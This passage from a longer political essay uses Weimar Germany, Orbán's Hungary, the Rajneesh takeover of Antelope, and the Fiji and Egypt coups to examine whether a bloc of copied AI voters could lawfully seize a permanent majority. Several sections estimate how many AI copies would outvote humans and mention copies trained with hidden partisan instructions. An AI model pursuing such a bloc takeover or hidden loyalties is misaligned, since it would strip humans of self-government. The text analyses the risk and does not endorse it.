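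Schmitt added that the chance is never quite equal, because holding office lawfully brings advantages beyond the powers listed in law. Governments decide in practice what vague terms such as "public order" and "emergency" mean. In doubtful cases, people presume that a government's orders are legal. Officials carry out the orders at once, while objectors must wait for a court. All three advantages helped Hitler in 1933. His government decided what the emergency was, officials treated its decrees as valid, and the arrested deputies were still in custody on the day of the vote.

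In the Prussian lawsuit, Schmitt defended the national government, while the opposing lawyers used his idea of the equal chance against it. His motives are open to question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* describes his defence of the constitution in these years as "at times barely distinguishable" from a call for a more authoritarian one. He joined the Nazi party in 1933.

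Schmitt's former doctoral student Otto Kirchheimer attacked the book almost at once. Adair–Toteff (2022) reconstructs the quarrel in *Kirchheimer and Schmitt on “Legality” and “Legitimacy”*. Schmitt had claimed that majority rule is tolerable only if the whole people are alike in some substantial way. Kirchheimer replied that a democracy needs freedom to form and express opinions, and that deciding by majority secures the greatest measure of freedom, including for people who differ. He also thought German authorities had already abandoned equal treatment by judging parties on their supposed aims, so that courts and police suppressed Communist activity while treating Nazis as fellow patriots.

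Schmitt and Kirchheimer's disagreement over whether voters must be alike matters for AI voters, who would differ from humans more than any two groups of Germans differed from each other. On Schmitt's premise, humans and AIs could never share an electorate, however well the AIs behaved. Kirchheimer's position is better, partly because anyone can use Schmitt's premise against any minority, as the Nazis did. But Kirchheimer's defence of majority rule also assumes that opinions change, so that the minority can persuade some of the majority.

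### Does unbroken legality make a government legitimate?

Nazi jurists wanted the takeover to count as both a revolution and a lawful succession. In JUSTICE, Pauer-Studer describes how this led Ernst Rudolf Huber, a student of Schmitt's, into a contradiction. Huber wrote in 1939 that the Weimar constitution was dead from the moment Hitler became chancellor, and that the Nazi state rested on new foundations, chiefly the Enabling Act and a 1934 law that stripped the states of their authority. But both laws were valid only because parliament had passed them under the Weimar constitution's amendment article. Huber avoided the contradiction by giving up legality as the test, arguing instead that a law's validity depended on its fit with the principles of the National Socialist movement.

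Others stressed continuity, since Hitler governed by emergency decree, as Brüning had. Pauer-Studer objects that the earlier decrees aimed to preserve a democratic system, while the later ones aimed to destroy it. Her objection is strong in Hitler's case but a little generous to Papen, whose decree removed an elected government.

The continuity argument fails for a more general reason. If a lawful origin were enough, any outcome reached by lawful steps would be legitimate. In *Political Extremism and Liberal Democracy*, the political theorist Benjamin Schupmann (2018) argues that anyone who takes democratic procedure as the source of legitimacy must accept that the people may create a Nazi state if they do so lawfully. He prefers to base legitimacy on individual liberties and checks on power, with majority voting built on top of them, and would let no majority change them. In *Carl Schmitt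 and Democratic Cannibalism*, an interview with 3:16 AM, he says constitutions "cannot legitimately commit suicide" but may lack defences against it. Post-war Germany wrote such defences into its constitution.

The obvious objection to Schupmann is that somebody must decide which liberties are fundamental, and that locking them in binds later generations who never voted on them. He accepts that the list is debatable and that his remedies may look authoritarian. The remedies still seem justified where the alternative is what happened in 1933, but it is less clear how they would apply to a majority that left every liberty intact.

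### Numbers without coercion

Hitler needed coercion because he was short of votes, but a bloc of AI voters that grows by copying need not have that problem. In the earlier example, with 100 million human votes, 67 million AI votes win a simple majority. Winning two-thirds of all votes, and in a proportional system two-thirds of the seats, would take 100 million × 0.467/0.283, or about 165 million AI votes, which is little more than one further doubling. The Nazis could not reach the two-thirds threshold even with 44 per cent of the vote, a militia and a third of their opponents' seats empty, but it would delay a copied bloc only briefly.

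Such a bloc could pass its own enabling act in a full chamber where every opponent could speak freely, and no court could find a defect in the vote. The legal case against the Nazis' Enabling Act rests mostly on the arrests, the rule change and the armed men, and this vote would involve none of them. So whether the steps were lawful doesn't determine whether the result is a takeover.

The German case cannot prove that an AI majority would amount to a takeover. It also has no parallel to the step on which everything else in the AI scenario depends, a law that gives millions of new voters the vote, because the Nazis had to win over existing voters. Their aims may differ as well, since Hitler had announced in advance that heads would roll, whereas an AI majority might want something as harmless as cheaper electricity.

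Schmitt's principle that every party must have an equal chance of winning a majority is a better test than legality, but it would be harder to apply to AI voters. The Nazis violated it by banning their rivals. An AI majority could leave every party legal and every election honest, and humans might still have no chance of winning, because even a unanimous human vote would fall short. Whether that violates the principle depends on why humans have no chance. If AI voters listen to argument and sometimes change sides, human parties can compete for their votes as they would for anyone else's. If AI voters are copies that always vote alike, human parties are certain to lose even though they can campaign freely.

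Holding office would make this worse, because a government that depended on AI votes would also interpret the rules on copying and registration. It could stretch the term "separate voter" as far as Hitler's government stretched "public order" in 1933. Officials would apply its reading immediately, and the new voters might already have voted in an election by the time a court ruled on it.

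## How a two-thirds majority rewrote Hungary's rules after 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in a free election, whereas Hitler's government needed arrests and armed men to get its two-thirds vote. In April 2010 Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally, the KDNP, took about 53 per cent of the list votes and 263 of the 386 seats, or 68 per cent. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and two-thirds of its members could amend any part of the constitution.

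One article of the old constitution required four-fifths of deputies to agree on the procedure for drafting a new one. That article could itself be changed by a two-thirds vote, so the new majority deleted it. In April 2011, about five weeks after receiving the bill, parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44. Two opposition parties boycotted the vote, and the government held no referendum. The Fundamental Law took effect on 1 January 2012.

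### Rules that bind the next government

Hungary already had some laws that only a two-thirds majority could change. The Fundamental Law, which calls them cardinal laws, extended them to matters that are part of everyday politics elsewhere, such as the basic rules on taxes and pensions. A party that later won an ordinary majority could form a government but could not change these rules.

The majority changed the Constitutional Court in stages. It changed the nomination procedure so that it could choose judges without the opposition, and raised the number of judges from 11 to 15. After the Court struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax, the majority barred it from reviewing most budget and tax laws, as Telex's *Hungarian Parliament passes law ousting Orbán-allied president* (2026) recounts. In 2013 it abolished the judges' age limit of 70, which would have ended the terms of several judges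 it had appointed. The same year it limited the Court's review of constitutional amendments to whether they had followed the right procedure. From then on, if the Court struck down a law, the majority could reinstate it by writing it into the constitution.

A new electoral law cut parliament to 199 seats, with 106 filled by districts and 93 from party lists. It abolished the second round of district voting, in which opponents of the leading candidate had been able to combine. It also introduced "winner compensation". Many electoral systems add losing candidates' votes to their party's list total, but Hungary now did this with part of the winner's vote too. If a candidate wins a district by 20,000 votes to 15,000, the winning party gets the seat and 4,999 list votes, the margin less one.

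| Election | Winner | List votes | Seats | Share of seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | Fidesz–KDNP | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 68.1% |
| 2014 | Fidesz–KDNP | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2018 | Fidesz–KDNP | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2022 | Fidesz–KDNP | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 67.8% |
| 2026 | Tisza | about 53% | 141 of 199 | 70.9% |

In the 2014 election, the first under the new law, Fidesz's vote share fell by nearly eight percentage points, but the party kept its two-thirds majority with no seat to spare. Without winner compensation, it would almost certainly have fallen short of two-thirds.

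### Who could stop a budget

The Fundamental Law also gave a few appointed officials power over the budget. While public debt exceeds half of GDP, each budget must plan to reduce that share. A three-member Budget Council had to approve the budget before parliament could adopt it, and could refuse if the draft broke the debt rule, according to the law firm CMS's *Hungary's parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026). The members are the governor of the central bank, the president of the State Audit Office and a chair whom the president of the republic appoints, according to Portfolio's *Itt a Költségvetési Tanács ítélete a jövő évi büdzséről!* (2026). Another article allowed the president of the republic to dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by 31 March.

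Together these rules could bring down a government. Suppose a new party wins 110 of the 199 seats and drafts its first budget. The Council finds that debt will not fall and withholds its approval, so parliament cannot lawfully adopt the budget. In April the president may dissolve parliament and call an election. The Council's three members and the president could all have been chosen under the previous majority, for terms of five to twelve years.

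The Council appears never to have used its veto against Orbán. mfor.hu's *Döntött a kormány* (2025) reports that the Council warned of serious risks to debt reduction in the 2026 budget but let the budget through. By then its members included Mihály Varga, the central bank governor, who had until recently been Orbán's finance minister.

When Orbán's successors abolished the Fiscal Council's budget veto in the summer of 2026, a finance ministry official called it an empty formality. She said budgets had met the debt rule on paper, and governments had then overshot their deficit targets without consequence. Infostart's *Eltörlik a Költségvetési Tanács vétójogát* (2026) reports her speech and the reply of a KDNP deputy, who said that the veto and the debt rule, on a German model, were there to prevent reckless spending. According to bne IntelliNews' *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's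 path from Orbán era*, the government also argued that Fidesz appointees could use the veto to block its policies and potentially trigger new elections. Both of the government's arguments can be right, because officials who never used the veto against their allies might still use it against a government they oppose.

The government's 2027 budget planned for debt to fall from 77.5 to 77.2 per cent of GDP. The European Commission expected a deficit 0.3 points of GDP higher than the government did, according to Világgazdaság's *Kiakadt a költségvetési bizottság elnöke* (2026). That would cancel roughly the whole planned fall in debt, so even this small difference between forecasts could have given a hostile Council reasonable grounds under the rule to veto the budget. The Council no longer had a veto by then, and it unanimously raised no fundamental objection, as 444's *Nem talált kivetnivalót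 a Magyar-kormány első költségvetésében a Költségvetési Tanács* (2026) reports.

Ordinary control of the budget also gives a government considerable power. In December 2026 the government's majority on the budget committee backed an amendment that, according to the committee's opposition chairman, would take about 70 billion forints from the courts and prosecutors. Világgazdaság reports that government deputies proposed it only after the general and detailed debates had closed.

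### Autocratic legalism and the popular mandate

Kim Lane Scheppele, a sociologist of law at Princeton, called this way of governing "autocratic legalism" in 2018. Elected leaders use their mandate, along with constitutional and legal changes, to dismantle the checks on their own power. Each step follows the correct procedure, and many of the resulting rules resemble those of respectable democracies. Germany has a debt brake, for example, and Britain elects its parliament in single-round district contests. Scheppele argues that observers have to judge how the rules work together. Hungary's budget rules are an example, because a debt limit, an expert council and a dissolution clause are all unremarkable unless the same party's appointees control all three.

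Orbán's government replied that it was carrying out the will of the voters. Orbán called the 2010 election a revolution in the polling booths. His side argued that the old constitution dated from 1949, under Communist rule, and that even the thoroughly revised text of 1989 was, by its own terms, temporary. Voters renewed the mandate in 2014, 2018 and 2022.

The argument that voters gave Fidesz a mandate is weakest for 2014, when Fidesz won under rules it had written and 55 per cent of voters chose other parties. Fidesz had also not campaigned for a new constitution in 2010. The argument is stronger for 2022, because Fidesz won 54 per cent of the vote, a majority under any electoral system, although public money and friendly media had helped it win.

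### The election of April 2026

Orbán lost the 12 April 2026 election to Tisza, the party of Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider who had broken with him two years earlier. RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban* reports that Orbán conceded the same night. *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (Report, 2026), relaying Reuters, gives Tisza 141 seats and Fidesz 52. Fidesz won 10 of the 106 districts, down from 87 four years earlier.

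The president, Tamás Sulyok, refused to resign. He had headed the Constitutional Court, and a Fidesz-led parliament had elected him president. In July the new majority voted 139 to 6 to amend the Fundamental Law and end his term, and this time Fidesz boycotted the vote. Sulyok could have sent the amendment to the Constitutional Court, but according to Telex, the Court could have examined only the procedure because of a limit Fidesz imposed in 2013. He signed the amendment. It also brought back the age limit of 70, which removed four of the Court's 15 judges, including its president. It restored the Court's power over budget and tax laws and shortened the list of cardinal laws.

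Winner compensation was still law in late November, though a deputy leader of Tisza's parliamentary group said he personally favoured abolishing it. He also complained that the National Election Committee still contained members whom Fidesz had installed for nine years, according to Portfolio's *Új választási rendszer jön, megszüntetné a győzteskompenzációt a Tisza* (2026). The Fundamental Law remains in force while the country drafts a replacement. Magyar expects the drafting to take about a year and says the next election will follow new rules, according to 444's *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (2026).

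The new majority has also used Fidesz's methods against Fidesz. A June amendment limits prime ministers to eight years, counting terms since 1990, which bars Orbán, according to Brussels Signal's *Magyar bars Orban return with eight year limit on prime ministers* (2026). The July amendment bars anyone with twelve years in parliament from standing again. Fidesz says this excludes more than half of the current opposition deputies, while Tisza, a new party, loses almost nobody. The government says the limit will bring in fresh perspectives. In its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), the Hungarian Helsinki Committee objected that the public had only five days to comment on the draft, although the law on consultation requires at least eight.

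Opinion outside the parties is divided. Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* quotes Human Rights Watch as saying that the constitutional changes recall the Fidesz era. It also reports that András Baka, a former Supreme Court president whose term Orbán's majority cut short, thinks they are justified if they lead to a new constitutional order. Removing a president, as the winners had promised to do, seems easier to defend than deciding which opponents voters may elect.

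### Did the opposition have a real chance?

The 2026 election showed that Hungarians could still vote their government out, but it doesn't settle whether the contest was fair in 2014 or 2022, when the same rules helped Fidesz keep its majority. By Schmitt's test of the equal chance, the opposition always had some chance of winning office, but it needed a landslide to govern freely. Bluewin's *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (2026) notes that if Tisza had won fewer than two-thirds of the seats, the Constitutional Court could have blocked its reforms.

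Tisza got its landslide partly from the electoral system Fidesz had designed, which rewards the largest party. Fidesz apparently did not expect another party to overtake it. Under a proportional system, Tisza's 53 per cent of the vote would have won it 105 to 110 seats, and Magyar would have had to govern with Sulyok, the full Court, the cardinal laws and the Budget Council's veto still in place.

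### If the majority never changed its mind

Unlike the German case, Hungary offers a rough parallel to the franchise law that the AI scenario depends on. After 2010 parliament let ethnic Hungarians abroad become citizens without moving to Hungary, and from 2014 they could vote by post for party lists. In 2014 Fidesz won about 95 per cent of the roughly 128,000 valid postal votes. These votes probably gave it one or two seats, enough to decide whether it kept its two-thirds majority. The parallel does not extend to copying, because these voters were people with family and cultural ties to the country and nobody could manufacture more of them.

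A bloc of copied AI voters would need far fewer votes to win a two-thirds majority under Hungarian rules than under a proportional system. In the earlier example, with 100 million human votes, and 20 per cent of humans and 95 per cent of AIs on the same side, a proportional system required about 165 million AI votes. Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in 2014 with 45 per cent of the vote. Putting q = 0.45 into the vote formula gives 100 million × 0.25/0.5, or 50 million AI votes, a third of all votes cast. This assumes that the AI voters are spread across the districts and that their opponents stay divided, as Hungary's were in 2014.

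Orbán lost because many of his voters changed sides and most of his opponents gathered behind one party. AI copies that always vote alike would never change sides. A united opposition would still defeat a bloc of 50 million copies, because the 55 per cent of all voters who opposed the bloc's side would receive the bonus for the largest party. If the bloc doubled again, to 100 million, the opposition could win only if nearly every human joined it.

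Entrenched officials could help such a bloc return to power if it lost. If they vetoed budgets and forced repeated elections, human turnout would probably fall, while AI voters would vote every time.

Fidesz's voters could leave, so it protected itself against defeat with nine-year appointments and laws that only a two-thirds majority could change. A permanent AI majority would have no reason to entrench anything. It could keep short terms, ordinary laws and an independent court, so observers looking for the signs of autocratic legalism might find none.

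## How newcomers outvoted a town in Oregon, 1981–85

The Rajneesh movement, a religious group led by the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh (later known as Osho), needed only 55 voters to take over the town of Antelope, Oregon, which had just 31 voters before the movement arrived. The takeover is the closest human parallel to an electorate that grows by copying, because one organisation chose who came and when. The movement won Antelope by votes alone. When it tried to win the surrounding Wasco County, officials blocked its new voters and some of its leaders used poison.

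### Ninety-seven ballots

In June 1981 the movement bought a 64,000-acre ranch about 20 miles from Antelope and planned a city there called Rajneeshpuram. Planning rules limited the ranch to farming, and the land-use group 1000 Friends of Oregon fought the new city in court. It argued in its brief that urban development belonged in the nearest town, Antelope. The New Republic's *Antelope's Last Stand*, written in May 1982, describes what followed. Members of the movement, who called themselves sannyasins, bought seven properties in the town and applied to build a printing plant with 111 workers, almost three times the town's population. The council held back the permit, saying the town was short of water. Then the sannyasins asked about vacancies on the school board, although they had their own school on the ranch.

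The established residents tried to dissolve the town, which would have passed its planning and tax powers to the county. A judge let the vote go ahead over the sannyasins' objections. The figures come from an AP report printed beside Claussen's *Balfe, Kouns face runoff* (1982) in a student newspaper. Antelope had 40 residents and 31 voters in 1980, but by polling day, 15 April 1982, 98 people had registered, six of them that morning. An earlier count had found 39 established residents and 35 newcomers on the roll, enough to dissolve the town if each group had voted together. The proposal lost by 55 votes to 42.

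All 55 sannyasins voted to keep the town, so everybody else must have voted to dissolve it. Because each group voted as a bloc, the result depended only on their sizes, and the newcomers had 12 more votes than they needed.

By August 1984 members of the movement held all six council seats, and only about 15 other people still lived in the town, according to a local report from that month reprinted in Columbia Gorge News' *Antelope?*. In September the town voted 57 to 22 to call itself Rajneesh. Frances Dickson, a former city official quoted in another Columbia Gorge News reprint, said that the newcomers had already changed the street names and that she expected the last six families to leave.

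Residents had worried most about money, since the council could raise taxes to pay for roads and services that only the newcomers wanted. They believed that Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, had vowed to tax them out of town, which she denied. Policing also changed. The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble* describes how the movement armed its "peace" patrol in Antelope with semi-automatic weapons in 1984. That June, Rajneesh police arrested Jim Opray, a resident who had been picketing against them, in his home. The county's district attorney quickly rejected the charge.

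The school district covered the commune as well as the town. A press clipping in the Reagan Library reports on a levy that would have paid for 19 children from outside the movement to attend school in the nearby town of Madras. Rajneeshpuram voted against it by 307 to 5 and Antelope by 52 to 2. Only seven people in the district voted for it, so many of the children's parents had presumably stopped voting. These families were now a persistent minority on the matters they cared about most, and they needed the majority's consent even to send their children to school elsewhere.

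### The buses to Wasco County

After losing ground in the dispute over Rajneeshpuram's status as a city, the movement turned to the three-member court that governed Wasco County, according to Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election*. Two of its seats were up for election in November 1984. On 6 September the movement announced Share-A-Home, a programme that bused homeless people to the commune from cities across the United States and offered them free room and board. AP's *Wasco clerk rejects new voters* (1984) reports that the programme had brought in 3,000 people by 10 October, of whom about 2,300 remained.

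The movement probably had too few voters to win the county. The county had roughly 12,000 registered voters, according to Offbeat Oregon, a local history column. AP's *Rajneesh foes sustain efforts* (1984) puts the commune's regular population at 1,700, some of them from abroad, and the movement handed in more than 3,000 new registration cards. Turnout in the county that November was a record 92 per cent, according to Archives West's *Rajneesh Legal Services Corporation records*. If all 4,700 of the movement's people had been able to vote and had backed it, and 92 per cent of the 12,000 had voted against it, it would have won only about 30 per cent of the vote. To win a two-way contest, it would have needed the support of about 29 per cent of the other voters at that turnout, or a turnout below 39 per cent among them if they all opposed it.

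Some of the movement's leaders broke the law to try to win control of the county. Sheela and others planned to infect residents with salmonella so that they would be too ill to vote, and tested the plan by contaminating salad bars in The Dalles, the county seat. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts 751 people with severe food poisoning, in two waves between 9 September and 10 October, and traces most of the infections to 10 restaurants. Nobody died, though a newborn baby nearly did. The victims included the county clerk, Sue Proffitt. Two members of the county court who had criticised the movement had already fallen seriously ill in August, after drinking water that its staff gave them during an inspection. In 1986 Sheela pleaded guilty to attempted murder and assault.

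Officials stopped the plan before they knew who was behind the poisoning. On 10 October Proffitt rejected all new voter registrations in the county until election day and gave each applicant an automatic hearing. She was responding both to the commune's plan and to a campaign against it by Joanne Boies, from the city of Albany. Boies wanted several thousand Oregonians to stay near The Dalles for a few days and register there to outvote the commune. State officials warned that this was illegal and could bring a five-year prison sentence. Boies replied that her side had as much right to vote in the county as the homeless people the movement had brought there.

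Oregon's secretary of state, Norma Paulus, announced two days later that she would hire 50 lawyers to examine the applications. *Wasco voter registration scrutinized* (Berns, 1984) reports that the county had by then sent hearing notices to 174 applicants, only 19 of them at Rajneeshpuram. At the first hearing, on 23 October, officials accepted 14 of about 200 people. The movement's last declared candidate withdrew three days later, and nobody from the commune attended the second hearing. On election day 249 residents of Rajneeshpuram voted, but almost none did so in the county, state or federal contests. By the end of the year nearly all the homeless people had left. The commune collapsed in 1985, and Antelope took back its old name the following year.

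### Were the newcomers entitled to vote?

These people's right to vote was a separate question from why they came and who influenced their votes. Oregon required voters to be adult US citizens who lived in the county and had lived in the state for at least 20 days before the election. Paulus added that they must intend to stay after the election, which was the most controversial part of her review. She said neither the Oregon Supreme Court nor the US Supreme Court had sufficiently defined how to establish intent, so she and her deputies wrote their own criteria, based on where applicants lived and worked and their past involvement in the community. She also said she would welcome a legal challenge that clarified the law.

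In *Carrington v. Rash* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that Texas could not deny the vote to a soldier who had made his home there. The Court said states could insist on genuine residence but could not exclude a group because of how its members might vote. Officials could therefore lawfully ask the homeless arrivals whether they meant to stay, but could not reject them because they might vote for sannyasins. The criterion of past community involvement fits poorly with this ruling, because any recent arrival would do badly on it and a homeless one worse. But the same hearings applied to Boies's supporters, and most of the first notices went to people outside the commune. The hearings seem defensible as an emergency measure, though the criteria were too improvised to serve as a model.

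In the best-known court case of that month, a federal judge refused on 12 October to strike out parts of Oregon's complaint that the city of Rajneeshpuram was an unconstitutional establishment of religion (Frye 1984, *U.S. District Court opinion and order*). Her order did not deal with who could vote.

The Antelope sannyasins had a stronger claim to vote than the homeless arrivals, because the movement owned homes and a business in the town. The county automatically challenged 68 of the 97 ballots because those voters had registered less than 30 days earlier. Only 55 sannyasins voted, so at least 13 of the challenged ballots came from the other side, which had also been adding voters. Both sides promised to go to court over the result, but the town survived and the newcomers went on voting there.

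### Did the movement bring them in to vote?

The sannyasins who moved to Antelope had mixed motives. Opponents counted 12 in the town when the council called the vote on dissolution and 27 by late March, and 55 voted in April. David Knapp, who handled the movement's dealings with officials, attributed the growth to a housing shortage on the ranch. This was partly true, since the dispute over Rajneeshpuram had pushed the movement's building plans towards Antelope, and its leaders offered to sell their property there if they got their city. But a housing shortage doesn't explain why so many registered to vote in the last two days. Motive matters less in law than in politics, because someone who moves to a town to change its council, and then stays, is still a resident.

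The movement denied that it had brought the homeless people in for their votes, but strong evidence contradicts this. A week before Share-A-Home began, canvassers were already collecting signatures for two independent candidates, using a car registered at Rajneeshpuram. At dinner, adult American citizens were reminded over a loudspeaker that they could register to vote. Some people said that staff withheld food, clothing or bedding from those who refused, and one man said he was beaten in his tent. The movement announced that it would stop bringing people in on 18 October, the day after the last date on which a new arrival could meet the 20-day rule.

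### Did the leaders direct their votes?

Asked in 1982 how the sannyasins in Antelope would vote, Sheela replied that she could not say: "Our people are not robots." All 55 then voted the same way. This doesn't prove that anyone ordered them to, because the 42 people on the other side were also unanimous, and each group had an obvious interest in the result. The school levy vote is better evidence of a disciplined bloc. More than 98 per cent of voters at Rajneeshpuram rejected the levy, although their shared religion and employer might also explain that. The vote on renaming the town was less uniform, with 22 votes against the change when only about 15 people from outside the movement still lived there, so a few sannyasins may have voted to keep the old name.

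No one knows how the homeless people would have voted, because officials accepted so few of them as voters. The leaders could bus them in and give them registration cards, but could not check how they voted. Some insisted on registering in The Dalles instead of at the commune. On 21 September, after Sheela scolded a mass meeting of them about their behaviour, 225 went to the bus depot in Madras. They would probably have voted much less uniformly than the sannyasins, so the figure of 4,700 united votes was optimistic.

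### Buses and copies

The newcomers resemble AI voters because an organisation chose them, timed their arrival for a vote and tried to control how they voted. Boies's volunteers fitted that description too, although they were Oregonians. Migrants are not generally like directed voters. They usually come for work, safety or family, nobody assembles them for an election, and they disagree about politics like anyone else. Some of Antelope's alarm was an ordinary fear of strangers, and a town has no right to keep its old majority for ever.

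The Oregon case is a weaker analogy when the voters are copies of an AI. Share-A-Home reportedly cost more than $1 million, or over $300 for each registration card, and its recruits needed beds and meals and could leave. Copies would cost their owner far less. Some Delaware towns already let companies vote. Testing whether voters intend to stay would achieve little with AI voters, because their owner could move or delete them.

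Most of what the public learned about life inside the commune in 1984 came from people who had left, who told reporters about the loudspeaker, the missing bedding and the pressure to register. Officials at the first hearing could also question its 200 applicants one at a time. At 200 a day, hearings for the 67 million AI voters in the earlier example would take more than 900 years. Officials could instead examine the single design that all the copies shared, which would be quicker and might reveal more than any interview. But they would need access to the system and a way to detect hidden instructions, because copies trained to support one party might never include a dissenter who would tell a reporter about those instructions.

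## Why the army removed elected governments in Fiji and Egypt

Officials in Oregon kept the Rajneesh movement's recruits from voting in the county elections. In Fiji in 1987 and Egypt in 2012, nobody stopped the voters and the winners took office, but the army removed them after about a month in Fiji and a year in Egypt. These two cases test the last step of the argument about AI voters, which is that officials and soldiers will obey whoever wins.

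### Fiji: a month in office

Fiji was a British colony until 1970. By the 1980s it had two communities of nearly equal size, indigenous Fijians and Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors had come from India, mostly as indentured labourers. The independence constitution reserved 22 of the 52 seats in the lower house for each community and eight for everybody else. The Alliance Party, led by indigenous high chiefs, had governed since independence. It lost an election in 1977 but stayed in office because the mainly Indo-Fijian National Federation Party failed to put forward a prime minister.

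In April 1987 a coalition of the Federation Party and the new Labour Party won 28 seats to the Alliance's 24. Its leader, Timoci Bavadra, was an indigenous Fijian, but only seven of its 28 members were. In *Evidence, ideology and miscalculation*, the historian Deryck Scarr calls the government Indian-dominated and stresses that it won only a minority of the votes. The Alliance did receive slightly more, 49 per cent to 47, under a system that gave each elector several votes. According to *The 1987 Westminster Constitutional Crisis in Fiji* (Tagupa 1988), a royal commission recommended in 1975 that some seats no longer be tied to race, but the Alliance government kept the old system to protect its hold on parliament.

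On 14 May ten masked soldiers walked into the chamber while Lieutenant-Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka, the army's third-in-command, watched from the public gallery. The soldiers led Bavadra and his colleagues out at gunpoint to waiting trucks (Ewins 1992, *Colour, Class and Custom*). The governor-general, Ratu Sir Penaia Ganilau, who represented the Queen, condemned the coup and refused to swear in Rabuka's council. But within about a week he had dismissed Bavadra's government, dissolved parliament and granted the soldiers an amnesty. Tagupa notes that Ganilau left the constitution in force and claimed to be using his powers under it.

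In September the two parties agreed on a caretaker government with equal numbers from each. Rabuka decided that this would defeat the purpose of the coup, so he took control again and declared a republic. According to GlobalSecurity's *1987 Coup*, a new constitution in 1990 reserved majorities for ethnic Fijians in both houses, and more than 12,000 Indo-Fijians and other minorities left the country in the two years after the coups. By 1989, government figures showed an ethnic Fijian majority for the first time since 1946.

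### Why the Fijian army acted

Bavadra's government controlled the ministries and, in law, the budget, but never the army. More than 90 per cent of the rank and file were indigenous Fijians, and in a count from the early 1970s only 36 of 1,030 servicemen were Indo-Fijian. Indo-Fijian politicians had asked for balanced recruitment since the 1960s. When Bavadra's coalition repeated the demand, the army replied that balanced recruitment would damage its professionalism. Tagupa argues that the soldiers were loyal to the Crown and the paramount chiefs rather than to the constitution, and that Bavadra did not see how an army would react to a threat to its privileges. Ganilau was both the Queen's representative and a high chief, so he could claim the soldiers' loyalty on both grounds.

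The election also threatened the chiefs' institutions. A separate administration ran many of the affairs of indigenous Fijians, and the prime minister chose the minister who supervised it and chaired the Great Council of Chiefs. Chiefs who had dominated these offices for over 20 years had lost the right to fill them.

Scholars disagree about how far the coup was about race. Rabuka said that he had acted to protect indigenous Fijians, many of whom feared for their land. Ewins reports that the historian Brij Lal called this fear unfounded, because the constitution restricted changes to the land laws. Robertson and Tamanisau argue that an upper class was recovering power from a party that the trade unions had founded. The former prime minister, Ratu Sir Kamisese Mara, joined Rabuka's council the day after the coup, which fits their account. The explanations are compatible, since frightened voters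 and displaced chiefs could both have wanted the government removed. Under either explanation, the coup depended on an army made up almost entirely of indigenous Fijians.

The comparison with AI voters is limited because Indo-Fijians were people whose families had lived in Fiji for generations, and nobody had created them to win an election.

### Egypt: a president without a parliament

Egypt had no new voters or ethnic divide of this kind. The army took power in February 2011, when mass protests forced out President Hosni Mubarak, and a council of senior generals ruled by decree. The new party of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement the old regime had banned, then won nearly half the seats in the lower house.

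On 14 June 2012, two days before the final round of the presidential election, Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court ruled the lower house of parliament invalid because parties had contested the third of its seats meant for independents. The generals dissolved the house, and as the presidential polls closed on 17 June they issued a decree that gave them legislative power and control of the budget until Egypt had a new parliament. The decree also gave them the final say over military appointments and going to war. Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood won the presidency with 51.7 per cent of the vote, but by then the generals had taken much of the office's power.

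Morsi tried to recover the legislative power that the generals had taken by decree. In July he recalled the dissolved parliament. The deputies met briefly, and the court suspended his order the same day. In August, after gunmen had killed 16 soldiers in Sinai, he retired the defence minister and the chief of staff, cancelled the generals' decree and took legislative power himself. No general resisted. He appointed Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the head of military intelligence, as the new defence minister.

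In November 2012 Egypt's president, Mohamed Morsi, dismissed the prosecutor general, a Mubarak appointee, and issued a decree making his own decisions immune from judicial review until a new constitution took effect. His supporters said the judges who had dissolved parliament were about to dissolve the assembly drafting the constitution. His opponents said he was placing himself above the law. Large protests followed, many judges stopped work, and he withdrew most of the decree in December.

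Islamists dominated the drafting assembly, yet the constitution it wrote protected the army. The defence minister had to be an officer. A defence council made up mostly of military and intelligence chiefs would review the military budget instead of parliament. Army courts could still try some civilians. In December, 64 per cent of voters approved the text, on a turnout of about a third.

Morsi nominally controlled the police and ministries, but they often did not do what he wanted. Police fell back when protesters reached his palace in December, and thousands of officers went on strike in March 2013. When he imposed a curfew on three cities along the Suez Canal, residents ignored it and soldiers did little to enforce it. Fuel shortages and power cuts grew worse in June 2013 and eased soon after his fall. The Brotherhood called this sabotage by officials, and some of it may have been, but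 panic buying and aid from the Gulf states to his successors could also explain much of the change.

On 30 June 2013 huge crowds demanded that Morsi resign. Sisi gave him 48 hours to meet the protesters' demands, and on 3 July the army detained him and suspended the constitution. Adly Mansour, the new president of the Supreme Constitutional Court, became interim president. Security forces killed hundreds of Morsi's supporters that August, and Sisi won the presidency the next year.

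Sisi's supporters called these events a popular revolution. The protests were enormous, and Morsi had alienated many of his own voters. But the size of a crowd can't show what a majority wants. The parliamentary election that might have shown it was due to begin in April, until a court halted it in March.

The two governments held different instruments of power.

| Instrument | Bavadra, 1987 | Morsi, 2012–13 |
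| --- | --- | --- |
| Force | Never held the army | Could replace top generals; never commanded the army's loyalty, and the police obeyed selectively |
| Administration | Appointed ministers; had no time to change the senior civil service, where indigenous Fijians predominated | Appointed ministers and governors; much of the staff came from the old regime |
| Money | Legal control, but no time to pass a budget | General budget from August 2012; never the military's |
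| Courts | Could appeal to them, but none restored his government | Never held them; judges removed the parliament and blocked its replacement |

Morsi, in Egypt, held more power than Bavadra had in Fiji, and he stayed in office longer. The army removed both leaders, but in Egypt the courts had already dissolved the lower house of parliament, which might have defended Morsi.

### Why losers usually accept defeat

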